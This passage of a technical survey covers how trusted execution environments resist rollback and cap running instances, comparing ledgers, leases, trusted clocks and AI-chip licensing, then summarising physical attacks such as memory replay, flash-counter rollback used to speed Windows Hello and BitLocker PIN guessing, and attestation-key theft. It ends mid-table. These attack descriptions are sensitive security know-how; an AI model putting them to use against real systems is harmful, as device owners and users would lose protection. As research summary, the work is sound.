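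The same overlap prevents the host from appointing two successor groups. Each group would need final statements from two of the three old endorsers, so at least one endorser would have to name both groups, but an endorser finalizes only once.

A dishonest coordinator gains nothing by keeping one endorser in both groups. It could name $e_1$, $e_4$ and $e_5$ as the new group and finalize only $e_2$ and $e_3$, which leaves $e_1$ with a working key. But every signature also covers the list of the signer's own group, and $e_1$ still signs under the old list, so its signatures do not count towards a receipt from the new group. The provider's service also becomes more fragile, because the new group now stops if either $e_4$ or $e_5$ crashes.

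The service keeps its original identity whenever its endorsers are replaced, so a customer who has been offline for a year needs to remember only that identity. The coordinator supplies the current list of keys and the attestations. The customer can rely on them because an attested endorser signs under an inherited identity only after its activation checks succeed.

Nimble cannot process requests during a handover. Replacing three endorsers took about 0.8 seconds with 100,000 ledgers and 7 seconds with a million. The million-ledger handover required moving 1.68 gigabytes. A provider could shorten the interruption by dividing the ledgers among several groups.

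If a majority of endorsers crash before the provider replaces them, the ledgers are permanently locked, because no group can produce a receipt and too few old endorsers are left to finalize. Angel and colleagues suggest that customers regularly save a snapshot of their ledgers' latest links in a place they trust. After such a crash, customers can ask for a new service that starts from the most recent snapshot that they or the provider has, using receipts to check that it is genuine, though it may lack some recent entries. The provider cannot force this on customers, because the new service has a new identity that they must accept.

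### Speed, code size and proof

Angel and colleagues tested Nimble on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with three endorsers in separate data centres of one region. With AMD's SEV-SNP and an in-memory store for the ledgers, Nimble handled about 50,000 reads or appends a second. Half of the requests took less than 2.5 milliseconds and 90 percent took less than 3.2. This was a best case, because the store kept only one copy and would have lost everything in a crash. With Azure's replicated storage, reads were as fast as before, but appends fell to about 2,600 a second and typically took 30 to 40 milliseconds, with a few taking up to two seconds.

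These totals cover many ledgers at once. A bank with a single ledger that waits for each receipt before its next update could make about 400 updates a second if each receipt took 2.5 milliseconds, but only 25 to 33 with the replicated storage. Intel's counters allowed 4 to 12 updates a second.

Nimble's customers have to trust about 2,300 lines of code, including the program that checks receipts. Angel and colleagues count 1,100 lines for ROTE, which cannot replace its members, and 55,500 for CCF, Microsoft's ledger that runs a complete replication protocol inside TEEs. They proved the safety of Nimble's core protocol with Dafny, a tool for computer-checked proofs. For replacing endorsers, the paper gives the shorter argument in words described above. The SGX version of the endorser does not support replacement.

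Existing software needs changes before it can use Nimble. Angel and colleagues spent three person-months adapting HDFS, a widely used file system for large data sets, and wrote 1,689 lines of code. To keep HDFS fast, they recorded only every hundredth operation in the ledger. At full load, an attacker could therefore undo the last few tens of milliseconds of work.

### Detecting an attack or recovering from it

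Nimble can detect that a file is out of date, but it cannot restore the latest version if the host has deleted it. Chu and colleagues call this rollback detection, as distinct from rollback resistance, in which the program also recovers its data and continues. Detection alone turns a rollback into a denial of service. They class Nimble as resistant, but this is true only while the provider's storage still returns the latest data.

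Four other systems make different choices. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) protects SGX enclaves with a group of helper enclaves that a blockchain sets up. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues) presents SVR3, which the messaging service Signal built to let users recover their data with a PIN. Rollbaccine (Chu and colleagues) copies disk writes to a second machine. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Rebound, which lets authorised people roll a system back.

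| System | What customers trust besides the TEE | After a rollback attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimble | The identity of the original endorsers | Detects it | 2.5 to 40 milliseconds for a typical append |
| Narrator | A blockchain, at set-up only | Detects it | 3 to 8 milliseconds per update on a local network |
| SVR3 | At least one of three clouds and its type of TEE | Keeps the guess count, or loses the user's backup | $0.0025 per user per year |
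| Rollbaccine | A record of current members, kept in CCF | Recovers from a backup machine | At most 19 percent on most workloads |
| Rebound | An outside monotonic counter | Detects it, but permits and logs authorised rollbacks | Less than 5 percent on long software builds |

### Narrator: a blockchain for set-up only

Recording every update on a public blockchain would be slow and expensive. Niu and colleagues cite waits of up to an hour for Bitcoin and an average fee of $1.60 per transaction. Narrator therefore uses the blockchain once, to make sure only one group of helpers exists. After that, 2*f* + 1 helpers store a hash of each program's latest state, and up to *f* of them can be down at any time.

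Each helper registers the hash of its sealing key, which exposes a second helper on the same machine. The blockchain accepts changes to an existing entry only from the key that created it, and a helper starts work only after it receives proof that the blockchain accepted its entry. The host therefore gains nothing by showing the helper an old copy of the ledger. If the helper crashes before the proof arrives, it can never join, because nobody can distinguish the crash from an attempt to form a second group. Niu and colleagues did not implement the blockchain part.

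Like Memoir, Narrator records each request before the program carries it out. With five helpers on a local network, Narrator processed about 6,000 updates a second. The group of helpers is fixed, so a provider cannot replace one whose machine has failed permanently.

Niu and colleagues also found that a flaw in how ROTE's machines rejoin their group after a restart lets an attacker create two running groups. In Narrator, a helper accepts a restarted member only after at least *f* others have confirmed that the helper itself still belongs to the group.

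### SVR3: counting guesses in three clouds

SVR3, by Connell and colleagues, addresses the PIN attack. Signal users who lose their phone can recover their account settings and contacts with a PIN, which is short enough to guess if attempts are unlimited. SVR3 keeps the count of guesses in enclave memory and never writes it to disk, so the host has no sealed file to restore.

The system has three clusters of servers, on Intel SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP in Google's and Amazon's own Nitro enclaves. Each cluster holds a different secret key for every user. To test a PIN, a phone needs an answer from all three, and each cluster counts the request before it answers. After a set number of answers, the cluster deletes its key. If there are *n* clusters, each gives at most *u* answers and every guess requires *t* + 1 of them, an attacker gets at most

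$$\left\lfloor \frac{n u}{t+1} \right\rfloor$$

guesses. With *n* = 3 and *t* = 2, this is simply *u*. An attacker who breaks into two clusters still faces the limit in the third.

The servers in a cluster agree on each guess through a modified version of Raft, a standard replication protocol. In production, a cluster has seven servers, and five must agree. Any two sets of five share at least three servers, so the count of guesses stays correct even if an attacker with physical access rewinds the memory of two servers.

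Signal's own administrators could start a second cluster, but it would be empty. Existing servers pass their data only to an attested server running exactly the same code, and that server becomes a member only if the cluster agrees. New software therefore cannot read the old version's data. Users' phones have to store the secrets again on the new servers, and Signal runs both versions side by side for about 90 days.

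If a cluster loses too many servers at once, its keys are gone. Most users could simply back up their secret again, since their phones still hold it. Only those who lost their phone at about the same time would be locked out. A bank couldn't recover its balances this way, because its customers don't hold a second copy of them.

By 2024, Signal had rolled out part of SVR3 to millions of users and was deploying the rest. A recovery took 365 milliseconds. Connell and colleagues considered moving the replication protocol out of the trusted code, as Nimble does, but decided against it for the time being. The log would then be in untrusted storage, and the key encrypting it would become a new single point of failure. The replication code is only 1,541 lines long, so moving it out would save little trusted code.

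### Rollbaccine: copying the disk

Rollbaccine protects unmodified programs in a confidential virtual machine. It sits between the file system and the disk, encrypts every write and sends a copy to a backup machine, which also runs in a TEE. It keeps hashes of the disk's contents in protected memory, where the host cannot replace them. After a crash, the machine gets these hashes from the backup, checks its whole disk against them and replaces every block that does not match.

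Rollbaccine waits for the backup only at writes that programs already mark as having to survive a power cut, such as a database's record of a completed payment. It copies other writes in the background, because waiting at every write would be slow. This gives a program the same protection against an attacker as it had against an ordinary crash. If a program counts PIN guesses but never makes sure that the count has reached the disk, a host can still erase guesses with a well-timed power cut.

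The PostgreSQL database lost 15 percent of its throughput in a standard test, and its response times rose by 19 percent. A simulated mail server, which forces data to disk at every fourth operation, lost 71 percent of its throughput. Recovery is also slow, since checking a 600-gigabyte disk took more than six minutes.

Chu and colleagues also report that Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast as the Nimble version of HDFS at write-heavy work. They had Nimble record every operation instead of every hundredth, which is the fair setting if no completed write may be lost. HDFS then waits for one signed entry after another and manages fewer than a hundred operations a second. However, Rollbaccine protects only disks on machines that run it, while Nimble can also protect data in an existing cloud storage service without the provider changing it.

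A host could pretend that the main machine had crashed, wait for the customer to start a replacement and then run both. To prevent this, Rollbaccine gives every restarted machine a new identity and records the current members in CCF. The replacement contacts at least one member of each earlier group, and from then on that member ignores the old machine. The old machine can no longer complete any write that must survive a crash. But it does not need the backup for reads, so the published protocol appears to let an isolated old machine keep answering reads from outdated data.

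### Rebound: rollbacks that the owner wants

All of these systems treat every return to an earlier state as an attack, but software companies often go back to the previous release when a new one proves faulty. Burke and colleagues designed Rebound to allow this without letting the host do the same.

In Rebound, a rollback creates a new state that reuses old content. Suppose release 57 crashes and an administrator wants release 55 back. A trusted program checks that the rules allow it, creates state 58 with the content of release 55, and records who asked for the change and why. The counter rises from 57 to 58. If the host instead supplied the files of state 55, the trusted program would reject them as before.

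An attacker could also try to show the administrator an old list of releases, so that a version with a known security hole still seemed acceptable. Rebound prevents this by computing one hash over the list of versions, the list of recovery points and the log, and sealing that hash with the current counter value. The company can mark a bad release as unusable. The mark stays in the record even after the company deletes the release, so nobody can bring the release back by hiding the mark.

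Burke and colleagues tested Rebound on automated software builds. It added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5 percent to the time of complex ones. Rebound needs a monotonic counter from a TPM or an outside service, so it does not replace a ledger like Nimble. A malicious administrator can still order a harmful rollback. The log would record who ordered it, but if the rollback restored a bank balance, the money from the earlier payments would already be gone.

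### A ledger as a register of instances

These systems protect a program's history, which is different from limiting its copies. Niu and colleagues, for example, define forking as two instances starting from the same state and reaching different ones. A thousand instances that all stay in the same state would not count as a fork under this definition.

However, a ledger could hold a list of instances. Angel and colleagues do not propose this use, but Nimble's commands are sufficient for it. Suppose a program has its own ledger and a cap of *k* = 2 instances. At start-up, each instance creates a key to identify itself, reads the list with a fresh nonce and, if there is a free place, appends its public key with a quote that attests the key. It does no work until it has a receipt.

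If one instance is already on the list, at position 7, and two more start at the same moment, both find a free place and try to append at position 8. The endorsers accept only the first append, and the other instance reads the list again, finds it full and stops. Unlike ROTE's per-machine tables, a Nimble ledger is not tied to any machine, so instances in different data centres can share one list. Anyone reading the list has to check the quote in every entry, because the host can append entries of its own.

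The list shows which instances have started, but not which are still running. An instance could record its shutdown, but not if the host cuts the power first. Its entry would then take up a slot forever, so the list needs a rule for when entries expire.

The list also cannot include an instance that never writes to the ledger. A program's code can make it wait for a receipt before doing anything useful, but a host that has the code can remove this check and run the altered program anywhere. The altered program has a different measurement, so it cannot open the original's sealed files or obtain secrets by attesting as the original. If it needs neither, the host can run any number of copies without any entry in the ledger. The list is therefore complete only for programs that need something unregistered copies cannot get, such as a decryption key that the key's owner releases only to listed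 instances.

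## Leases: from fresh state to a cap on running instances

A ledger such as Nimble's can list the instances of a program that have started, but it needs a rule for removing those that have stopped. A lease provides this rule by giving an instance permission to run that expires at a set time unless the instance renews it. Enforcing a cap of *k* instances then requires a service that releases the program's secrets only to attested instances, a protected record of the instances it has admitted, and a lease for each of them.

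### Counting at the release of a secret

If a program needs a secret to work, such as the key to a bank's database, the service can count working instances as it hands out the secret.

The count is correct only if each release of the secret reaches just one instance. That instance must therefore keep the secret in memory and never seal it to disk, where a clone on the same chip could unseal it.

The service also has to know that a genuine new instance will receive the secret. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) showed how a host can impersonate one. In some SGX frameworks the measurement covers only a Python interpreter, which loads its script from disk later. The host starts a genuine interpreter with its own script, which asks the processor for attestation reports containing data the host chooses. An ordinary program outside the enclave uses such a report to pass attestation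 and receive the secret, which the host can then read and give to any number of copies.

Their remedy gives every instance its own measurement. The verifier issues a one-time token, and the host's loader adds a page containing the token and the verifier's identity to the enclave. This page changes the measurement in a way the verifier can calculate in advance. The enclave accepts its configuration only from that verifier, and the verifier accepts each token once. If the host loads two enclaves with the same token, only the first gets the secret. The protection slowed real applications by 1 to 13 percent.

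### ReplicaTEE: an upper limit set by the owner

Cloud companies add instances of a program when demand rises and remove them when it falls. If the program runs in enclaves, its owner would have to be online to attest each new instance and send it the secret. *ReplicaTEE* (Soriente, Karame and colleagues, 2018) gives this job to a provisioning service that itself runs in enclaves.

The owner also sets the largest number of instances that may run at once, because extra instances can weaken limits inside the program. If a login service allows three password guesses per account and each instance keeps its own count, ten isolated instances allow thirty guesses. The system works as follows:

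1. The owner attests the provisioning service, gives it the program's measurement, secret and upper limit, and can then go offline.
2. When the cloud company wants another instance, it starts one. The service attests it and records it as attested.
3. The service counts the instances it has recorded as running. If the number is below the limit, it sends the new instance the secret and an end-of-lease time, and records it as running.
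4. As the leases approach their end, the service sends a later end time to every instance it still has recorded as running.
5. If the company asks to remove an instance, the service marks it for deletion and stops renewing its lease. The instance counts towards the limit until the lease ends, because the host may have kept it running.

The service renews leases without waiting for a signal from the instance, so a crashed instance keeps its slot until the company reports it. This wastes a slot but never exceeds the limit. The published pseudocode creates a greater risk by handling deletions in the same pass as renewals, which runs as the leases approach their end. The service could therefore free a slot shortly before the old instance has to stop. To be safe, it has to wait until some time after the lease has ended before freeing the slot.

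The provisioning service consists of several enclaves, one of which acts as master while the others stand by. A network fault or a dishonest host can produce two masters at once, so the enclaves all read and write the record in a separate, shared store. The store runs on 2*f* + 1 machines and gives correct answers even if an attacker controls *f* of them. *Seamless Provisioning and Decommissioning of Trusted Execution Environment-based Applications in the Cloud*, a shorter account of the system, explains that Intel's counters and ROTE do not suit this task because each protects the state of a single enclave, while the masters have to share theirs.

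With three storage machines, the prototype admitted up to 85 instances a second. Each admission took about 270 milliseconds, of which attestation took 260. Renewing or ending a lease needs only a change to the record, which took less than a millisecond.

### Last-Level Defense: checks while the program runs

ReplicaTEE relies on each program to stop when its lease ends. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) moves this task into a runtime, a layer of code inside the enclave that surrounds an unmodified program. The system allows one instance of each program at a time, so a cap of three would need three separate leases.

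Without leases, a server checks with the existing instance when a new one starts to see whether it is still running. No reply could mean that the existing instance has crashed or that its reply was blocked, so the server must either risk having two instances or risk never letting a crashed program restart. With leases, the server can wait a fixed time for the old instance's lease to expire, then let the new one run.

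The runtime checks the lease at least once a second and before any system call that could reveal the program's state. If the lease has expired and can't be renewed, the runtime shuts down the enclave. An enclave can send results outside only through system calls, so an instance without a lease may compute for up to a second but cannot deliver anything. In a standard database test, the whole system increased MariaDB's response times and reduced its throughput by less than 12 percent each.

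The host could also attack the lease service. If it could run two copies of the service with separate records, each would hand out a full set of leases, and a cap of three would allow six instances. To prevent this, the lease service keeps the leases in memory for speed but must also write every change to a replicated store. It shuts down if it finds that another copy has changed the record there. The runtime also accepts only lease services that belong to one particular store.

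The store's own machines are fixed in advance, and each has a hardware counter that holds a number and the identifier of the current instance. As in the earlier method of raising a counter at start-up, only one new instance can claim the next number, and any competing instance stops. The successful instance must then wait, because an older instance checks the counter only once every *P* seconds and may not yet have detected that it has been replaced. If every clock is within ε of the true time, each instance's measurement of an interval can be off by up to 2ε. The two instances' errors may be in opposite directions, so the new instance waits for *P* + 4ε. Fernandez and colleagues ran a model checker on this election and found no case of two simultaneous leaders among about 450 million states.

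### Three slots and a fourth instance

Suppose a program may have at most three running instances, and each lease lasts ten seconds. All clocks are within 0.1 seconds of the true time. Each instance checks its lease at least once a second and renews it every five seconds.

| Service's clock | What happens | Slots taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A, B and C receive the secret and leases until 10 s | 3 |
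| 3 s | D passes attestation and requests the secret, but the service refuses | 3 |
| 5 s | A and B renew until 15 s; the host has cut C's network, so C's request does not arrive | 3 |
| 10 s | C's lease ends; A and B renew until 20 s | 3 |
| 11.2 s | The service gives C's slot to D, with the secret and a lease until 21.2 s | 3 |

At 3 seconds, D is running the program's code but has no secret, so it can do nothing useful. The host gains nothing by cutting C's network, since C stops and loses any unsaved work.

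The host could instead freeze C at 4 seconds and resume it a minute later. C would continue from the instruction where it stopped, with the secret still in its memory and no indication that time had passed. D would have the slot by then, so if C continued until its next regular check, four instances would run for up to a second. C therefore has to read the clock whenever it resumes after an interruption, before it does anything else.

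C's lease can still expire between the check and the output. The host can let C check its lease at 9.9 seconds, freeze it just before it sends a result, and wake it a minute later. C then sends the result without a valid lease. *T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) closes this gap with Intel's transactional memory, a processor feature that carries out either all of a group of memory operations or none. The enclave checks its lease and hands over its output in one transaction. If the host interrupts the transaction, the processor undoes both steps. The host can still delay the output afterwards, but C produced it while its lease was valid.

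The lease limits only how many instances run, so more can exist. While C is frozen and D is working, four instances hold the secret in memory.

### When the service can reissue a slot

The table's 11.2 seconds come from the worst case. Let *E* be the time at which the lease ends, ε the largest error of any clock, and *P* the longest time between checks. An instance whose clock is slow by ε reads *E* when the true time is *E* + ε, and may run for another *P* before it checks. If the service's clock is fast by ε, it shows *E* + 2ε + *P* at that moment. The service can therefore safely reissue the slot once its own clock shows

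$$T_{\text{reissue}} = E + 2\varepsilon + P$$

which is the rule that Fernandez and colleagues use. In the example, this is 10 + 0.2 + 1 = 11.2 seconds.

The same margin delays recovery after an honest crash. If the lease lasts *L* seconds and the instance last renewed it *a* seconds before it crashed, its replacement has to wait for

$$L - a + 2\varepsilon + P$$

With renewals every five seconds, the wait is between 6.2 and 11.2 seconds. Even if the operator knows that the machine has burned down, the service has to wait, because its only evidence is a report from the untrusted host. An instance that shuts down cleanly can avoid the wait by erasing the secret and sending the service an authenticated message confirming the erasure.

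Shorter leases free a crashed instance's slot sooner, but the store must handle more renewals. A million instances on ten-second leases need at least 100,000 renewals a second, and twice as many if they renew at the halfway point. ReplicaTEE's store handled 9,800 changes a second with three machines and 4,700 with five. At 9,800 a second, a million instances could each renew only once every 102 seconds, so leases would have to last at least that long, and a crash could block a slot for nearly two minutes. Even that rate is optimistic for a single program, because ReplicaTEE stores a program's whole list of instances as one record and rewrites that record at every change.

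The owner can spread the load by dividing the cap among separate services. Twenty services, each with 50,000 slots, together enforce a limit of one million without sharing a record, and each needs to handle only 5,000 renewals a second. But one service may refuse an instance while another has free slots.

Short leases also make the lease service a single point of failure. If it goes down for longer than a lease, every instance stops. At 85 admissions a second, one ReplicaTEE service would then need more than three hours to readmit a million instances.

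### Where the time comes from

A lease needs a clock that the host cannot control. ReplicaTEE used Intel's trusted-time function, which Intel has since withdrawn from Linux. Fernandez and colleagues assume a trusted clock and leave its design to later work, but note that the runtime could query an outside time server each time it reads the clock.

The cap holds if an instance's clock is fast, because the instance stops early, or if the service's clock is slow, because the service reissues slots late. The cap fails if an instance's clock is slow or the service's clock is fast by more than ε.

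A host can slow an enclave's clock by delaying messages from a time server. In the usual protocol, the enclave notes when it sends a request ($T_1$) and when it receives the reply ($T_4$), and the server reports when it received the request ($T_2$) and when it answered ($T_3$). The enclave then estimates how far its clock is behind:

$$\theta = \frac{(T_2 - T_1) + (T_3 - T_4)}{2}$$

This assumes that both messages take equally long. If the host delays the reply by 20 seconds, θ falls by 10 seconds. An enclave that trusted the result would set its clock back by 10 seconds, and its 10-second lease would last 20 seconds.

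An instance can avoid this problem by measuring only how long its lease has lasted. In T-Lease, the instance starts a countdown when it sends its request, and the service starts its own when it processes the request. Any delay between the two can only shorten the instance's time. Neither countdown depends on the date, but both have to run at roughly the right speed.

T-Lease measures speed with the processor's time-stamp counter, a register that counts up at a steady rate. The host can change the counter only while the enclave is interrupted, so an instance must renew its lease after every interruption. If each of a million instances were interrupted ten times a second, the service would receive ten million renewals a second instead of 100,000.

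The host can also change the counter's rate, so the enclave compares it with the time the processor takes to generate random numbers. Because that time varies, the host can still alter the rate somewhat without being detected. Trach and colleagues allow for clocks that run up to 50 percent fast or slow, and their model checker found the leases safe if the service counts three times as long as the instance. In the worst case, an instance whose clock runs at half speed takes 20 seconds to count to 10, while a service whose clock runs at one and a half times the normal speed counts to 30. With this factor of three, a crashed instance with a ten-second lease can block its slot for up to 30 seconds if nobody is tampering with the clocks.

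A TPM also has a clock, but a verified reading takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. *TriHaRd* reports that an attacker can misconfigure the clock to run up to 32.5 percent fast or slow. At the slow extreme, a ten-second lease would last 14.8 seconds. *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, reports that two trusted-time systems for SGX, Timeseal and T3E, lack secure synchronisation with other clocks. They could help an instance measure a countdown, but not compare its time with a fixed end-of-lease time.

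TriHaRd synchronises a group of 2*f* + 1 enclaves, of which up to *f* may have dishonest hosts. Each enclave contacts a time server about once a minute, and its clock may drift by at most 15 microseconds per second, or 960 microseconds over 64 seconds. After an interruption, an enclave stops giving out the time until *f* other members confirm that their clocks agree with its own. Because clock errors are about a millisecond, nearly all of the safety margin comes from the one-second interval between checks.

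An earlier system, Triad, let members adopt the fastest clock in the group, so one dishonest host could push the other members' clocks arbitrarily far ahead. A lease service that used Triad might then treat every lease as expired and admit a second full set of instances.

### One voting enclave per replica, without a clock

*Pallas and Aegis*, the 2026 consensus system in which replicas vote on whether to admit a restarted enclave, limits instances without trusted time. Decouchant and colleagues divide its work into sessions of several voting rounds, and a new instance replaces the old one only at the start of a session. The other replicas do not need to know whether the old instance has stopped, because they no longer count its votes.

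The change has to wait for a session boundary because replicas can disagree for a while about how far the current session has progressed. If a new instance could vote at once, some replicas might accept its votes while others still accepted those of its predecessor. Each replica also remembers the last session that every other replica joined, and rejects requests for that session or an earlier one. This stops an attacker from removing the current instance by replaying an old request.

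Frequent restarts slow the group down. In a group of seven, throughput fell by up to 13 percent when three replicas restarted in every session. In a group of 41, it fell by 69 percent when 20 restarted.

This method works because a vote has an effect only if the other replicas count it. A decrypted file is useful to whoever receives it, even if the other replicas ignore the enclave that decrypted it. A program whose output is useful without the group's acceptance therefore needs a lease and a clock.

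### Programs that need no secret

All the lease systems, like a ledger's list of instances, work only if the program needs something that the service can withhold. Soriente and colleagues state that a cloud provider can start any number of enclaves that need no secrets or confidential data.

A program also loses this protection if the secret leaks even once, because everyone who has it can then start copies without permission, and nobody can recall it. A bank could respond by encrypting its database with a new key, so that the old one no longer opens current records. A new key does not help if the secret protects something fixed, such as an AI model's trained weights, and somebody already has an unencrypted copy.

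### Renewable licences for AI chips

Some researchers propose limiting the hardware instead, through offline licensing, in which a chip stops working without a current licence, whatever program it runs. They aim to make smuggled or stolen chips useless and let regulators halt dangerous AI training by refusing new licences. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, credits the idea to two earlier reports, one by Aarne and colleagues and one by Kulp and colleagues for the research organisation RAND.

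Petrie describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. A licence is a small signed file that names one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles, 10¹⁵ in his example. At two billion cycles a second, that would last nearly six days. The chip counts down as it works and stops at zero.

The design has the same rollback problem as a sealed file. Each licence has a number, and the chip accepts only numbers higher than any it has used. If the chip keeps that record in ordinary flash memory, its owner can restore an old copy and reuse a licence. Petrie suggests storing the record in fuses that can change only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused ones. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a new random number at every start and accept only a licence that contains it.

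Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, builds this second method into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks each control a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or data routing. Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. The allowance falls with every operation and rises only when the block receives a licence for its latest random number. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of a chip like Nvidia's H100. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not stop legitimate work.

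Three other proposals describe the idea more briefly and differ mainly in who grants permission and what happens without it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) would let a chip shut down or continue at reduced capacity when its licence runs out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have a central authority decide on renewals, which it could use as a "pause button" for AI development, and warns that licences could be forged. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests regular authorisation by the company that provides the computing power, and acknowledges that firmware controls will not be perfectly secure.

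Petrie's licences run out after a set amount of work, whereas an enclave's lease runs out after a set time. The chip therefore needs no trusted clock, but an unused allowance does not expire, so an owner can leave a licensed chip idle for months and then use it. Petrie warns that owners could stockpile licences before a ban, and suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones. A regulator that wanted to cap the number of chips running at once could not safely give an idle chip's place to another chip, because the idle chip could start again at any time.

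Chip licences also count chips rather than copies of a program. If each copy of a model needs at least eight chips, 10,000 licensed chips can run at most 1,250 copies at once. If users find a way to run the model on four chips, the limit doubles to 2,500. Unlike an enclave lease, this limit also covers stolen and altered copies, but it doesn't cover copies on older chips or ordinary processors, which lack the licensing mechanism.

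## Physical attacks on memory, counters and attestation keys

A cap on enclave instances has to hold even against the machine's owner, who can open the case. Most enclave designs assume that nobody will tamper with the hardware, but since 2025 researchers have published several physical attacks that need less than $1,000 of equipment. An owner can put old data back into memory, reset a counter to an earlier value, or steal the key that proves a processor is genuine. The first two attacks falsify the records of one machine. Stealing the key does the most damage to a count, because whoever holds it can forge attestations for any number of enclaves that do not exist.

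### Putting old data back into memory

The processor encrypts an enclave's data before writing them to ordinary memory modules. Encryption alone does not stop the machine's owner from attaching equipment to the memory wires, recording an encrypted block and restoring it later. The first SGX processors, made for PCs, detected this with a tree of version counters and check values covering all protected memory. The top of the tree stayed inside the processor, so an old block no longer matched its counter.

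Intel left the tree out of its later server processors and used plain encryption instead, which adds only a small delay to each memory access. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, explain that each added level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory. But the processor has to fetch the levels from memory, which slows programs down, and the tree takes up space. Servers needed far more protected memory than PCs. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster: TEE.fail*, put the increase at a factor of 2,048, from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The tree would have needed four more levels to cover it.

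Johnson and colleagues write that the server version still protects secrecy, integrity and freshness against an attacker who controls only software. They acknowledge that it no longer protects integrity or freshness against an attacker who tampers with the hardware, and that it protects secrecy only if that attacker sees the encrypted data once and does not observe how they change.

In principle, a host could therefore undo a bank payment without restarting the enclave. It records the encrypted block that holds the balance of 300, requests payments until the balance is 0, and puts the old block back. The basic counter algorithm does not detect this, because it checks only after a restart. Even a program that reads its counter before every output may not detect it, because the program compares the counter with a number in its own memory, and the host can restore the balance without changing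 that number.

Software could also tamper with protected memory if two addresses led to the same location in it. Intel's server processors therefore mark each block that SGX has written, and their firmware checks at start-up that no two protected addresses share a location. Battering RAM, a 2025 attack, defeats such start-up checks with a small circuit board between the processor and the memory. The board behaves normally while the machine starts and later redirects protected addresses to locations that the attacker controls, according to The Hacker News (2025). This lets the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory under both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on machines with older DDR4 memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, reports that the board costs less than 50 euros and that the team extracted sensitive information from protected servers.

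Some newer Intel processors have a partial fix. A technical paper from Intel (2026) describes an optional mode that stores a short check value with every block of memory. The processor computes this value from the encrypted data, the address, some status bits and a secret key, so altered or relocated data fail the check. Because none of these inputs changes with time, an old block, like an old sealed file, should still be accepted if an attacker restores it to the same address with its old check value.

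Memory replay can also push the number of running instances above a cap. Suppose a lease service with three slots keeps its list of instances only in memory. A, B and C fill the slots, and the host then restores part of the list to its state before C was admitted. The list now shows a free slot, so the service admits D, and four instances run until C's lease ends. A service that checks every admission against a store on other machines would detect that C's entry is missing from its list.

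### Winding back a counter

Many PCs keep the state of their firmware TPM in a flash chip and protect it with RPMC, a counter built into that chip. In November 2026, Werling and colleagues published the first public analysis of how well RPMC resists attackers with physical access to the machine, and found two serious flaws.

Winbond, which has more than a quarter of the flash chip market, makes chips that leak the key that authenticates the counter if an attacker briefly disturbs their power supply at the right moment. The attacker can then sign false counter values. Intel's controller makes this worse because it sets up the same session key at every start, so a key that leaks once remains useful.

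The other flaw is in AMD's controller and does not depend on the make of flash chip. After requesting an increment, the controller does not read the counter back to check that it has risen. Only replies to reads are signed, so a device on the wires can block the request and falsely report success. The counter then keeps its old value, which still matches the old TPM state.

The counters are also not strictly monotonic. In chips from all three manufacturers tested, a counter that reached its highest value, about 4.3 billion, returned to zero at the next increment. Reaching that value took four to six weeks. Intel machines without RPMC resisted a simple attempt to restore old flash contents, apparently because Intel's security processor has its own counter. Werling and colleagues suggest that Intel return to that older method.

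The researchers used the two main flaws to guess PINs. Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, accepts four-digit PINs because the TPM limits guessing. According to Microsoft's documentation, the TPM locks after 32 wrong guesses and then allows one more every ten minutes. At that rate, trying all 10,000 PINs takes 69 days. The researchers restored the TPM's old state at each restart, which let them make about four guesses a minute on an HP laptop with an AMD processor. They made 34 guesses a minute against the start-up PIN of BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, on a Framework laptop with an Intel processor and Winbond flash.

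| PIN length | One guess every 10 minutes | Windows Hello with rollback | BitLocker with rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 69 days | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| 6 digits | 19 years | 168 days | 20 days |
| 8 digits | 1,903 years | 46 years | 6 years |

The times in the table are worst cases, calculated from the measured rates. Each demonstration tried 236 PINs before reaching the right one. On three laptops the TPM actually allowed only one new guess every two hours, so rollback saves more time there than the table shows.

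No manufacturer has committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Winbond, which first heard from the researchers in January 2025, says its engineers are evaluating the problem and may revise the chip. AMD could probably fix its controller with a firmware update. It acknowledged the report it received in February 2026 but has given no technical assessment. Microsoft rated the Hello attack moderately severe and promised to raise its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits. Intel considers its repeated session key a weakness rather than a vulnerability, because an attacker can exploit it only with a key leaked from a Winbond chip.

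A count of instances can fail in the same way as a count of guesses. Suppose a lease service relies on a firmware TPM to reject old copies of its list. Its owner saves the empty list and the TPM state, lets the service fill all *k* slots on other machines, then restores both and fills the slots again. If each restart took about a minute, as in the PIN attacks, and leases lasted an hour, the owner could have some sixty sets of *k* instances running at once. With ten-second leases, each set would stop before the next one started.

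The service can prevent this by waiting after every restart until any lease whose record it may have lost has expired. During that time it must not admit or renew any instance, so even a legitimate restart stops every running copy. The wait does not help against memory replay, because the service does not detect that its memory has changed.

### Stealing the key that vouches for a processor

Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block. An attacker who monitors the wires to memory can recognise repeated values and gradually build a dictionary of encrypted blocks and their contents. Two attacks published in the autumn of 2025 recovered secret keys this way while protected code was signing with them.

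| Attack | Protection broken | Memory | Equipment | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The key that signs a machine's quotes |
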